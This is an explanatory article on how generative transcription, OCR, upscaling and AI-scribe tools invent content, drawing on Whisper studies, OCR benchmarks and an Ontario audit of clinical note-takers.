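# Invented content in transcription, OCR, translation, upscaling and autocomplete tools

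## How a tool that converts can add content

A conversion tool is software meant to carry the content of a source into another form without adding to it. Speech recognition turns a recording into text. Optical character recognition, or OCR, turns an image of a page into searchable text. Machine translation puts a text into another language, and upscaling produces a version of an image with more pixels. Autocomplete, which proposes the next words as someone types, fits this definition least well because its source is only the start of a text and it is designed to offer new words. It belongs with the other four because people use it to write what they already have in mind more quickly.

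Many of these tools now run on generative models, which produce output that is likely given the input and the patterns in their training data. This helps a great deal with faded pages and noisy recordings, but it can also add content that nothing in the source supports, which researchers usually call hallucination. Faithful output contains what the source contains, including its mistakes and gaps. A photocopy of a letter, for example, reproduces a misspelt name. How far people expect a transcription or translation program to work like a photocopier is an empirical question.

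*Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models* (Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations in speech recognition as fluent transcriptions unrelated to the sound. The paper takes the recording as the standard, whether or not what the speaker said is true. If a witness gives the wrong date, a faithful transcript includes the wrong date.

### Repeatable, accurate and faithful

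Determinism, average accuracy and faithfulness are easy to confuse. A deterministic tool always gives the same output for the same input. A tool is accurate on average when it makes few errors over a large body of material. Faithfulness concerns a single output, and a tool that is deterministic or accurate on average can still produce an unfaithful page.

A language model can produce different texts from the same request even when its settings are meant to prevent this. The model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, which in theory makes the result repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 research article from the AI company Thinking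 Machines, describes a test that ran one request 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. The texts varied because the server processes many users' requests together. The size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add rounded numbers, and the tiny differences that result can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. When the researchers fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 texts matched. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) documents similar variation between processors and settings.

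Making a tool deterministic makes its output repeatable but no more faithful. If a deterministic tool reads a smudged 6 as an 8, it does so every time, so a user who runs the scan twice as a check gets a false confirmation. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) ran five vision-language models (language models that also take images as input) at temperature zero on Ancient Greek and Arabic text. The researchers had altered characters in the text before rendering it as an image, so the correct transcription was the altered version. The median rise in character error rate (the number of wrong, missing and added characters, divided by the number in the correct text) ranged from 10.6 to 42.5 percentage points for the vision-language models and from 2.5 to 6.1 for two conventional OCR programs.

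### How evidence and expectation combine

In a typical generative transcriber, the model's encoder turns the sound or image into a list of numbers that record its features. Its decoder then uses those numbers and the text written so far to compute the probabilities for the next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the model produces an end marker.

The decoder combines evidence from the source with a language prior, which is the probabilities the model assigns to text before it processes the audio or image. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) describes speech recognisers built on language models, in which the encoder determines which sounds occurred and the language model resolves what is still ambiguous. According to the paper, hallucination becomes more likely when too much is left for the language model to resolve. The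 prior cannot simply be removed, because the decoders of many modern recognisers learn an internal language model from the same pairs of speech and text used to train them to transcribe, as *Revisiting the Relation Between Language Model Perplexity and ASR Word Error Rate* (2026) reports.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence with expectation, describes this weighing. The probability of a reading, given the source, is proportional to how well the source fits that reading multiplied by how probable the reading was beforehand. A neural network does not perform this multiplication as a separate step, so the formula idealises its behaviour.

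Suppose an invoice has a smudged digit in its total. The marks fit a 6 with weight 0.6 and an 8 with weight 0.4. The prior favours 8 by 0.9 to 0.1, perhaps because similar invoices in the training data nearly always had an 8 in that place.

| Reading | Fit with the image | Prior | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 14% |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 86% |

Dividing each product by the sum of the two, 0.42, gives the probabilities. The tool prints an 8, although the image favours 6, and the output shows no sign of the smudge or of the 14% chance that the digit is a 6. The tool would print a 6 only if the image favoured it by more than nine to one.

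This is a sound bet. If the prior is right about invoices in general, an 8 is correct in about 86 of 100 such cases, and a tool that used only the image would do far worse. But the tool gets the digit wrong when the invoice really has a 6, and that unusual figure may be why somebody is looking at the invoice.

A strong prior can also override clear evidence. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) altered about 5% of the characters in 1,455 pages of English, Chinese and Korean text, printed the altered text legibly and had 15 systems transcribe it. Vision-language models will often return "problem" for a printed "prbolem". On the English pages, the word error rate (the equivalent of the character error rate for whole words) rose by up to 6.9 percentage points for general-purpose models and by less than 0.8 for conventional OCR. One general-purpose model, Gemini-3-Flash,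 stayed within 0.23 points, so not every model of this kind has the fault. In a separate test of a different model, scrambled words of four to six letters came back as the original word in 8 to 10% of cases. Scrambled words of eight letters or more never did, and neither did strings of random letters, which resemble no real word. Explicitly telling models not to correct anything removed roughly 30 to 50% of the added errors in the two models tested this way.

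When a model retains less of the source, it relies more on its learned expectations of what is likely. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-OCR, a model that compresses the image of a page before it reads the text. In the most compressed mode, its precision was 88% on ordinary English and 20% on random letters. In a mode that keeps more of the image, the figures were 98% and 62%. PaddleOCR-v5, a conventional program, lost only 4.9 points on the random letters.

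Karamolegkou and colleagues point out that a model may also be bad at recognizing unfamiliar sequences of characters, so these drops do not prove that every wrong word comes from the prior. To separate the two explanations, they compared each token's probability with and without the image. In one model, olmOCR, whole-word substitutions on the Greek pages depended less on the image than confusions between letters did, which is consistent with the influence of a prior. In another, Qwen3-VL-8B, whole-word substitutions depended more on the image than letter confusions did.

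The prior shapes correct output too. In *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the sound of single words with silence and measured how far the probability of the right word fell in six speech models. Depending on the model, the probability fell by half or less for 33 to 49% of the correctly transcribed words. Of the fifth of words and phrases that depended least on their own sound, the models still wrote about 80% after that sound was removed. The neighbouring sound may have helped, but a good part of an ordinary, correct transcript depends only weakly on the sound of the words themselves.

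### When the source carries no information

If the digit on the invoice is missing, the image fits a 6 and an 8 equally well. Multiplying 0.5 for each by the priors of 0.1 and 0.9 gives 0.05 and 0.45, so the tool prints an 8 with a probability of 90%. It is more confident in the 8 than it was with the smudge, because the smudge gave some evidence against an 8 and the blank patch gives none. The right output would be a gap, but a model leaves one only if its training has made an empty output more probable than any digit.

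The correct transcript of sound without speech is empty, so *AURA* (2026), a study of speech models, counts any text at all as hallucination. In *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), Gardella, Mariño and colleagues tested models on microfilmed documents from the Uruguayan dictatorship. They told the models to invent nothing and to mark unreadable text as illegible. On a region with no recoverable text, most of the models shown in the paper still wrote plausible words. Different models wrote different words for the same image, which is a good sign that the words came from the models' priors. *Seeing is Believing?* (2025) likewise attributes errors on blurred and partly covered documents to overreliance on the prior.

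Upscaling always involves some invention, because many different large images would shrink to the same small one, and the model has to fill in detail based on what it expects images to look like. *Hallucination Score* (2025) does not count new texture as hallucination if a viewer would not find it out of place, even though that texture is not in the source. The paper also notes that a blurry enlargement can be poor in quality without containing any hallucination, so blur is less misleading than hallucinated detail.

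### Misreading, omission and invention

A conversion tool can misread something that is there, leave something out, or add something. Gardella and colleagues call it a recognition error when a damaged "e" comes out as a "c", and a hallucination when a word comes out that fits the context but has no basis in the image or contradicts it. For speech, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) ask whether the text sounds at all like the audio in *HALAS*, a collection of errors that human annotators marked by ear. For images, *VHA* (2026) separates missing or altered information from unsupported additions.

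The boundary between misreading and invention is not sharp. The 8 on the invoice is a misreading because the smudge gave it some support, but the prior determined the result. Gardella and colleagues also found cases where a model replaced one person's name with another's, or one country with another, although the page was clearly legible. These substitutions look like misreadings if one compares only the letters, but in substance they are inventions.

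All three kinds of error are hard to notice in fluent output. Conventional OCR mistakes are often visible because they aren't real words, whereas a generative model tends to produce a real word in a grammatical sentence. An omission leaves no visible gap when the sentences on either side read well, and an invented sentence has the same spelling and punctuation as its neighbours. Barański and colleagues tested whether hallucinations could be detected by how improbable a language model rated their wording. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection, this method scored at most 0.62. A reader who has only the transcript faces much the same difficulty and has to check the recording.

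### What an average error rate conceals

The usual measure of a transcription tool is the word error rate:

word error rate = (substituted words + missing words + added words) / words in the correct text

Word error rate gives every error the same weight. In a transcript of 1,000 words, ten scattered slips, such as "a" for "the", add one percentage point to the rate. One invented sentence of ten words adds the same amount, though it may attribute to a speaker something that nobody said. In a smaller example from Koudounas and colleagues, "skip the medication" for "take the medication" counts as a single word error.

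Word error rate can rank speech recognisers in the wrong order for someone concerned about invented content. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort speech recognisers' errors into hallucinations and other kinds. On medical dialogues, Qwen2-Audio had a word error rate of 25.5% and hallucinated in 22.8% of the samples. HuBERT had a higher word error rate, 32.2%, but hallucinated in 12.0%. The hallucination figures are rough, since the language model agreed with a human judge in only about 60% of cases (two human judges agreed with each other in 71%), but the gap between the two tools' hallucination rates is wide.

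A low word error rate is a better guide to hallucination than a high one, but it doesn't rule hallucination out. Koudounas and colleagues found that their own hallucination measures track the word error rate closely where recognition is good, and much less closely where it is poor. Barański and colleagues found hallucinations in passages with a word error rate as low as 6.25%.

An average over many documents can also mislead, because a tool may be nearly perfect on most pages and fail badly on a few. In the Uruguayan test, the model with the lowest median character error rate had a median of 1.72% and a mean of 11.17%. The choice of test pages matters too, because the prior has little chance to cause errors on clean pages. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5-4B both got 0.35% of the words wrong on unaltered English pages. When the researchers scrambled some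 words on each page, the error rate on the unscrambled words rose to 1.2 times its former level for Gemini-3-Flash and 6.3 times for Qwen3.5-4B.

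## Speech recognition and the Whisper studies

Whisper is a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in September 2022. Anyone can download and run it for free, and developers have built it into call-centre software, captioning services and medical tools. Most research on invented content in transcripts concerns Whisper, which is widely used and open for anyone to test. Zolkepli reports in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) that the large-v3 version still has about 4.6 million downloads a month, compared with 568,000 for the nearest open competitor.

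### From sound to text

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) is OpenAI's own account of Whisper. The software cuts a recording into 30-second segments and turns each one into a spectrogram, a grid of numbers showing how much energy the sound has at each pitch at each moment. In the 2022 version, the grid has 80 pitch bands and a new column every hundredth of a second, so each segment becomes 240,000 numbers. The encoder and decoder then turn this grid into text, token by token.

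The decoder's first few tokens specify the language, whether to transcribe or translate, and whether to add timestamps. One of the possible tokens marks the absence of speech. An end token follows the last word. In a long recording, the decoder also receives the text of the preceding stretch, which helps with ambiguous sounds but can carry an error forward.

OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet that already had transcripts. Automated filters removed transcripts that looked machine-made or were in the wrong language, and staff inspected the sources with the highest error rates, but nobody checked the transcripts line by line. Plenty of text that matched nothing in the audio remained. During development, for example, the models kept writing names for the speakers, and the names were almost always wrong. Many transcripts name the speaker, but half a minute of audio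 rarely reveals who it is. A short round of extra training on transcripts without speaker names fixed this.

Radford and colleagues list "complete hallucination", which they define as a transcript unrelated to the audio, among Whisper's remaining errors. OpenAI had therefore disclosed the problem by the time outsiders began to measure it.

### Why silence can become "thanks for watching"

Many online videos end with "thanks for watching", and some have captions that include a subtitler's credit nobody speaks. A model trained on such captions assigns these phrases a high prior probability, and audio without speech provides no more evidence against them than the blank patch on the invoice did against an 8.

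The phrases Whisper produces fit this explanation. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, collected 121,378 texts that large-v3 produced for recordings without speech. "Thank you" made up 24.8% of them and "thanks for watching" 10.3%. A credit to the volunteer subtitlers of Amara.org appeared less often.

When a recording contains no speech, the model should output an end token immediately. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) found in *The Null Token Knows* that the model contains the information needed to do this. A simple classifier that read the decoder's internal state separated speech from non-speech perfectly on their 1,060 test clips. But the end token usually scored lower than some word, so the software wrote that word.

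Whisper's separate no-speech score works much better. The small version of the model produced text for 96.2% of the non-speech clips. When the researchers used the no-speech score to reject clips, with a threshold that lost at most 10% of real speech, the figure fell to 4.3%. But not every product uses that score. Zolkepli points out that vLLM, a popular program for running models on servers, has no setting for it, so the same model can invent more text in one product than in another.

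### The AphasiaBank study

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of the problem. It used recordings from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group without it. The participants retold fairy tales, described pictures and talked about their lives. The researchers took nearly 40 hours of English speech from 437 people and cut it into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each, 5,335 from speakers with aphasia and 7,805 from the control group. Human transcripts already existed for all of the speech.

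To find invented text, the researchers sent the segments to OpenAI's online Whisper service in April 2023 and again in May. They expected real speech to come out much the same both times and invented text to change. They flagged a segment if the two transcripts differed by several tokens and Whisper's text was longer than the human transcript. They then checked the flagged segments by hand. One speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". The April transcript continued with "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter", while the May transcript included an instruction to dip something in egg wash.

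The check confirmed inventions in 187 segments, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, because the check would have missed any invented stock phrase that appeared identically in both transcripts. The transcripts varied even though the researchers had left the temperature at zero. Whisper's published software raises the temperature in steps when a first attempt looks improbable or repetitive. If the online service did the same, that could explain the variation, and the output would have been most random on the segments that were hardest to transcribe.

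In most of the published examples the real speech is nearly word-perfect and the invention follows it:

| What the speaker said | What Whisper added |
|---|---|
| "he, the boy was going to, I'm not sure exactly, take the umbrella" | Several sentences, including "he killed a number of people" |
| "It might be a firefighter or whatever rescuer is coming" | A remark about a worker "who sustained critical shock" |
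| "Cinderella danced with the prince and..." | "Thank you for watching!" |

Over the two runs, the 187 segments produced 312 transcripts with invented text, and the researchers judged 38% of these harmful. Violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes appeared in 19%, made-up names, relationships or illnesses in 13%, and what the researchers call false authority in 8%. False authority covers website addresses and thanks to viewers, so the Cinderella example counts as harmful, as does the killing, although most readers would recognise the Cinderella text as a glitch. The categories describe harm that could result if someone relied on a transcript, and the study did not trace any transcript to actual harm.

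Inventions were more common for speakers with aphasia, at 1.7% of segments against 1.2% for the control group. The gap remained when the researchers matched the groups on age, education and other traits. They suspected that pauses contributed to it. On average, 41% of an aphasia segment contained no detectable voice, compared with 15% of a control segment. Within each group, though, this share was only slightly higher in segments with inventions than in the rest (42.4% against 40.6% for aphasia, 16.2% against 15.4% for the control group). In a regression that also included the number of words and the speaker's background, the link with pauses was statistically significant but modest. Its coefficient implies that an increase from 15% to 41% without voice is associated with about 28% higher odds of an invention. Segments with more words were also more likely to contain an invention.

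The researchers ran the 187 segments through Whisper again in December 2023, and only 12 still produced inventions. Chance cannot explain much of that drop, because 312 of the 374 earlier transcripts of these segments had contained inventions. The researchers attribute the drop to an update to Whisper in late November. They also tested a random sample of 250 segments from the full set and found one new invention. The familiar 1% figure therefore describes the online service as it was in spring 2023.

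The researchers found no comparable inventions when systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI transcribed the 187 segments, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. But the comparison was bound to favour the competitors because it used only segments on which Whisper had failed. The competitors' systems could have invented content in the other 12,953 segments.

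### The Associated Press investigation

An Associated Press investigation, *OpenAI's transcription tool hallucinates more than any other, experts say* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024), brought the research to a wide public in October 2024. Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*. The reporters interviewed more than a dozen engineers and researchers, some of whom gave far higher rates. A University of Michigan researcher studying public meetings had found inventions in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected. An engineer had found them in about half of more than 100 hours of transcripts, and a developer in nearly all of 26,000.

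These figures look irreconcilable with 1.4%, but they count different things. Koenecke and colleagues counted clips of about ten seconds, whereas the Michigan researcher counted whole meetings. Suppose that 1.4% of ten-second clips contain an invention and that each clip fails independently. A recording of 19 minutes contains 114 clips, and the chance of at least one invention somewhere in it is

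1 − 0.986¹¹⁴ ≈ 0.80

which is eight in ten. For an hour-long recording the chance is over 99%. Real failures probably cluster, and the interviewees' audio and versions of Whisper differed from those in the study, so the match is partly luck. The calculation does show that a low rate per clip and a high rate per transcript can describe the same tool. The interviewees' figures remain recollections without a published method, and nobody should use them as measurements.

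Burke and Schellmann also report that hospitals were using Whisper even though OpenAI advised against using it in "high-risk domains" and in decisions where errors could have serious consequences. Nabla, a company with offices in France and the United States, had adapted Whisper to medical language for a product that transcribes and summarises consultations. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using the product, and Nabla estimated that it had transcribed seven million visits.

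Nabla's software erased the original audio for what its chief technology officer, Martin Raison, called "data safety reasons". The company said it knew Whisper could hallucinate and was working on the problem, and that clinicians had to edit and approve each note. A clinician who reviews a note soon after the visit can compare it with memory, but after that no one can check a doubtful sentence against what the patient said. The article does not document an invented passage in a Nabla note, but this is weak evidence that the product was safe, because such passages would be very hard to find without the recordings.

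### Audio unlike the training data

Speech can trigger inventions too, particularly when it differs from a model's training data. Atwany and colleagues, whose automatic sorting of errors the previous section described, compared models across many kinds of recording. Whisper large-v3 hallucinated in 0.3% of samples from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings long used as a standard test. The rate was 4.5% on medical consultations, 15.4% on arguments before the US Supreme Court and 17.6% on air traffic control. Hallucinations were more common in sets of recordings that differed more from LibriSpeech, as measured by how differently a model represents them internally, with a correlation of 0.91 (1 would be perfect).

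In one example, from a test set recorded in homes, a speaker says the odd phrase "ripped ocean jumper" and large-v3 transcribes it as "Thank you." The stock phrases can therefore replace speech as well as fill silence. The exact rates may be unreliable because the language model that sorted the errors received only the two texts and could not check whether a strange transcript resembled the audio.

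Koudounas and colleagues call their benchmark SHALLOW. It gives each transcript four scores instead of one: for words added, replaced or lost, for how different the wrong words sound, for damaged grammar, and for changed meaning. The first of these weights the three kinds of word error unequally:

lexical score = 0.5 × added + 0.3 × substituted + 0.2 × missing

with each term a share of the total words. In one medical test sentence, "i can not rotate my neck" became "i can rotate my neck". One word of six is missing, so the lexical score is 0.2 × 1/6, or about 3 on a scale of 100. The meaning score, which relies on language models that compare the two sentences, is 61. Splitting "lightheaded" into two words, by contrast, produces a word error rate of 67% in a three-word sentence but a meaning score of only 9.

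The separate scores also distinguish models with nearly the same word error rate. Whisper large-v3 and Canary, a recogniser from the chip company Nvidia, averaged word error rates of 14.2% and 14.3% over ten sets of recordings. Canary had the better lexical score, 5.4 against 6.7, and Whisper was very slightly better on meaning. SHALLOW's developers chose the weights, and other weights could change a close ranking. SHALLOW, too, compares text with text. It is good at finding errors that matter, but many of them are ordinary mishearings, such as "cat" for "cut" in a question about an infected wound.

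Newer speech models, which attach an audio encoder to a general-purpose language model, also hallucinate more on some kinds of recordings than others. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) tested two of these models, Qwen-2-Audio and Voxtral-3B. Hallucinations were rare in speeches from the European Parliament and reached 20% in noisier telephone calls.

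### Measurements on recordings without speech

Recordings without speech make the cleanest test, because nobody has to judge whether a wrong word was a mishearing. Barański and colleagues assembled 301,317 such files, mostly everyday sounds, and left out music because they could not be sure it contained no singing. Zolkepli used 1,810 clips, including room tone, which is the faint background sound of an empty room, and music. A fourth team, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, tested whether changes to the encoder's internal activity could suppress the fault. All four teams measured large-v3 in its original form:

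| Study | Recordings | Share that produced text |
|---|---|---|
| Barański and colleagues | 301,317 files of sounds, noise and silence | 40.3% |
| Borodin and colleagues | 630 clips of silence, noise and music | 77.0% |
| Aparin and colleagues | Non-speech test set | 86.9% |
| Zolkepli | 42 clips of room tone | 61.9% |
| Zolkepli | 600 clips of music | 97.0% |
| Zolkepli | 1,168 clips of other sounds | 89.9% |

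The spread comes partly from the choice of sounds and partly from software settings and counting rules. If a lone full stop counts as output, Zolkepli's figure is 100% for all three kinds of recording. Length also matters. When Barański and colleagues cut or joined the same 200 sounds to different lengths, Whisper produced text for 52% of them at one second, 12% at ten seconds and 62% at thirty. The same sound often gave different text at different lengths, so the sound alone does not determine the text.

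Tests on ordinary collections miss most of this invented content because the collections' makers cut the recordings to the parts where someone is talking. Zolkepli searched two collections for obvious failures, meaning long repetitions and words transcribed where a detector found no speech. These failures appeared in 0.4% of clips from GigaSpeech, which consists of podcasts and YouTube videos cut to the speech. In AudioSet, which also comes from YouTube but includes audio without speech, 54.7% of clips had them.

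Model design makes a large difference. Borodin and colleagues tested 15 speech recognisers. The eight with a decoder like Whisper's produced text on 74 to 99.7% of the non-speech clips. The other seven, which use two older designs, did so on 1.9 to 61.4%, mostly in short fragments. These older designs process the sound in small steps and can output a "blank" at each one, so outputting nothing is routine. A decoder like Whisper's can output nothing only by ending the whole text.

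### Voice activity detection and lost speech

The usual remedy is to remove silence before the audio reaches the recogniser. A voice activity detector, a small separate model, estimates how likely each short slice of a recording is to contain speech. The software sends the recogniser only the slices that score above a threshold.

A speech detector works very well on clear speech surrounded by noise. Barański and colleagues added non-speech sounds before and after short recordings of people reading. Without a detector, 21.3% of the transcripts contained a detected invention, and the word error rate was 104.8% (it can exceed 100% because added words count as errors). With a detector called Silero, the figures fell to 0.2% and 8.0%. With WebRTC, an older detector, they fell only to 12.5% and 68.3%. The team counted only repetitions and phrases from its own list as inventions, so the figures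 exclude any others.

How the software uses the detector also matters. Borodin and colleagues tested Whisper's turbo version on long recordings. With the gaps between stretches of speech left alone, it wrote 62 words per minute of gap. When they used a detector to mute the gaps, it wrote 81. When they instead extracted each stretch of speech and transcribed it separately, Whisper wrote fewer than five.

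Raising a voice detector's threshold removes more noise but also drops more speech from people who speak softly, far from the microphone or over a bad line. Borodin and colleagues tuned one detector to reject no more than 10% of speech clips, and the share of non-speech clips that produced text fell from 96.2% to 1.3%. Losing close to 10% of speech would be unacceptable in a courtroom or a clinic, and the transcript would not show where words were missing. A detector may also work less well for some speakers than for others. When Koenecke and colleagues used one to measure pauses, it counted very weak speech as no voice. A product that cut those stretches might remove the words of the same people who are most affected by invented text.

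Changing the recogniser itself has the same problem. In another experiment, Borodin and colleagues retrained the small Whisper model's end token so that the model would stop more readily. The share of new non-speech clips for which it produced text fell from 91.7% to 3.3%, but it also returned nothing for 8.0% of clear speech clips, 42.7% of noisy ones and 38.7% of accented ones. The researchers then compared the original model with four modified ones. They scored each by adding its invented words per minute of non-speech to its lost words per minute of speech, with a weight on the lost words. On their figures, the original model scores best if a lost word counts as more than about 1.4 times as bad as an invented one. The comparison did not include a separate detector.

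Zolkepli found the trade-off in a version of Whisper that another group had tuned for Malay with extra non-speech audio. It wrote words on only 16.7% of the room-tone clips, but it recovered just 41.1% of short phrases spoken by a synthetic voice, against 69.8% for large-v3. Zolkepli then trained models on both silence with empty transcripts and spoken recordings of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. The best resulting model wrote words on 2.4% of the room-tone clips and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. Its word error rate on English audiobooks rose slightly, from 3.5% to 4.1%, and its accuracy across 58 languages also fell. The trade-off is therefore not inevitable, although this model still wrote words on almost half of a harder set of real recordings without voices.

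### Fewer errors overall

Whisper's defenders can reply that every transcript contains errors and that Whisper makes fewer than the tools it replaced, which is true when measured by word error rate. Radford and colleagues compared it with wav2vec 2.0, an earlier recogniser without a text-writing decoder. Both got 2.7% of words wrong on clear audiobook readings, but Whisper made 55% fewer errors on average on other recordings. This is a big improvement for anyone who needs a searchable record of ordinary meetings, and it would be odd to give it up because one short clip in a hundred contains invented text.

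Whether the improvement extends to inventions depends on the recording. The results of Atwany and colleagues allow a direct comparison between a version of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper large-v3:

| Recordings | Word error rate, wav2vec 2.0 | Word error rate, Whisper | Hallucinations, wav2vec 2.0 | Hallucinations, Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 53.0% | 23.4% | 22.7% | 10.1% |
| Medical consultations | 47.9% | 19.2% | 13.7% | 4.5% |
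| Supreme Court | 32.6% | 18.8% | 14.8% | 15.4% |
| Conversational speech | 43.4% | 15.5% | 6.2% | 7.9% |

Whisper has less than half as many hallucinations on meetings and about a third as many on medical consultations. On the other two sets, it gets far fewer words wrong but hallucinates slightly more often. The defence fails for recordings without speech. In tests by Borodin and colleagues, one of the older designs wrote text for 1.9% of non-speech clips, while large-v3 did so for 77%. The older design was also slightly more accurate on clear readings, with 1.65% of words wrong compared with 2.02% for large-v3.

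Invented sentences are also harder to notice than misheard words. A reader can easily correct "orchestra violence" to "orchestra violins", an example from Koenecke and colleagues, but nothing in a fluent sentence about a killing suggests that it is wrong.

There is less evidence on how Whisper compares with people. Radford and colleagues sent 25 recordings to five professional transcription services. The four that relied entirely on people beat Whisper by a fraction of a percentage point, and the fifth, where people worked with computer assistance, beat it by 1.15 points. Human transcripts can also be unfaithful, because people mishear, skip words and tidy up grammar. But the test counted wrong words and did not measure how often professionals add sentences that nobody said. They would have little reason to do so when a recording contains no speech, whereas large-v3 wrote words for 26 of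 42 clips of room tone.

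## AI note-takers in clinics and social work

Nabla's medical product uses Whisper only to transcribe the consultation, and then writes a summary. Software that records a conversation and writes a structured note from it is called an AI note-taker, or an AI scribe in medicine. Social workers use similar tools for home visits, assessments and meetings.

An AI note-taker first uses a speech recogniser to produce a transcript. A language model then selects what belongs in the note, rewrites it in professional language and files each statement under a heading such as history, examination or plan. *For the record* (2026), a review of these tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, distinguishes transcription, which requires fidelity to the spoken words, from writing the note, which requires judgment about what is clinically relevant and what can safely be left out.

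A note is supposed to leave things out, so it cannot be faithful in quite the same way as a transcript. Readers can expect at most that the conversation supports everything in the note and that nothing important is missing. People disagree about what is important, and this greatly affects the measured error rates.

### One remark through both stages

Suppose a patient on the telephone tells a doctor, "The rash on my arm isn't itchy." A false statement can enter the note at four points:

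| Step | Faithful result | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | "The rash on my arm isn't itchy" | The recogniser writes "is itchy" |
| Selection | The note includes the rash and the lack of itching | The model adds a fever, which often accompanies a rash |
| Rewriting | "Non-itchy rash on arm" | The model writes "on both arms" |
| Filing | The statement appears under history, as the patient's report | The statement appears under examination, as something the doctor saw |

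The last error is the hardest to spot because the statement itself is accurate but appears under the wrong heading, which presents a patient's description as a doctor's observation. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, found this error in two of the three commercial scribes they tested. In one telephone consultation, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient but could not. The note still included a physical-examination section describing the rash.

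Other errors in the same study also look like failures of the second stage, which can happen even when the transcript has a word error rate of zero. A heart tracing was recorded as performed in the clinic that day, although the patient still had to arrange it with reception, and a choice between two antibiotics was recorded as two prescriptions. In another consultation, a doctor mentioned a thumb splint but immediately changed to a wrist brace. Two of the products recorded the splint as treatment given.

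Transcription errors also reach the finished note. Nihal Haque, a Canadian geriatrician interviewed for Glauser's *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (2026), used a scribe that recorded a patient from Iran as coming from Iraq and a patient who had two alcoholic drinks a week as abstaining. Haque attributed both errors to the transcription. That is a very plausible explanation for the wrong country, but the drinking error could have arisen either in transcription or when the scribe wrote the note.

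### What the word "transcription" leaves out

Councils, suppliers and researchers commonly call the whole product an AI transcription tool, though transcription is only its first stage. *Transcribing trust*, the Ada Lovelace Institute's web page for a research project on these tools, notes that some generate documents formatted for public-sector systems.

A February 2026 CELCIS webinar, *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, shows how the name "transcription tool" shapes people's understanding. Stephen Morgan, who directs social work services at Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, called the council's tool, Magic Notes, "a Dictaphone and a typist". Morgan said the council did not ask it to analyse data and used it purely to transcribe conversations. Later, though, Morgan described features that involve editing as well as transcription. Users choose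 a template for each note. The template for general meetings keeps remarks about the weather and football, while the one for formal supervision removes them. The council also gave the supplier, Beam, 10 or 20 high-quality anonymised case notes to guide what the tool takes from a transcript.

Morgan relied on the comparison when discussing the council's data protection assessment. One question in the assessment is whether an organisation is using data in a new way, and Morgan answered that the council was not. Jed Meers, a law lecturer at the University of York, told the same webinar that the comparison was a neat way to explain the tool to the public, as long as the tool only transcribed.

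Many AI note-takers are designed to write documents after transcribing speech, a second stage that even critics of the tools can miss. After the Ada Lovelace Institute reported that some social workers were using AI to complete parts of care plans, a lawyer commenting in Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* called this concerning because the tools "are designed to transcribe the evidence only".

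### The Ontario audit

The most widely reported test of AI scribes comes from *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, a special report published by the Auditor General of Ontario in May 2026. The auditor examined how Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, chose the 20 approved vendors from which doctors, nurses and therapists could buy a scribe.

Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated consultations. The vendors ran them through their systems and returned the notes, which medical professionals from two provincial health bodies, OntarioMD and Ontario Health, then assessed. The audit calls these "transcription tests", although the evaluators were judging structured notes. Their comments recorded at least one kind of inaccuracy for each of the 20 approved systems:

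| Fault | Systems |
|---|---|
| Fabricated information or suggestions for treatment | 9 of 20 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed | 12 of 20 |
| Missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one test | 17 of 20 |
| Missed some or all of those details in both tests | 6 of 20 |

The fabrications included referrals to therapy and orders for blood tests that nobody in the recordings had mentioned. Some notes contained "no masses found", a finding absent from the recordings. This is probably a second-stage error, because it is a stock phrase from written examination notes. Fox and colleagues found that in one note Cetraben, a skin cream, had become cetirizine, an antihistamine with a similar name, and in another the painkiller ibuprofen had become nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug. Either stage could have introduced the wrong drugs.

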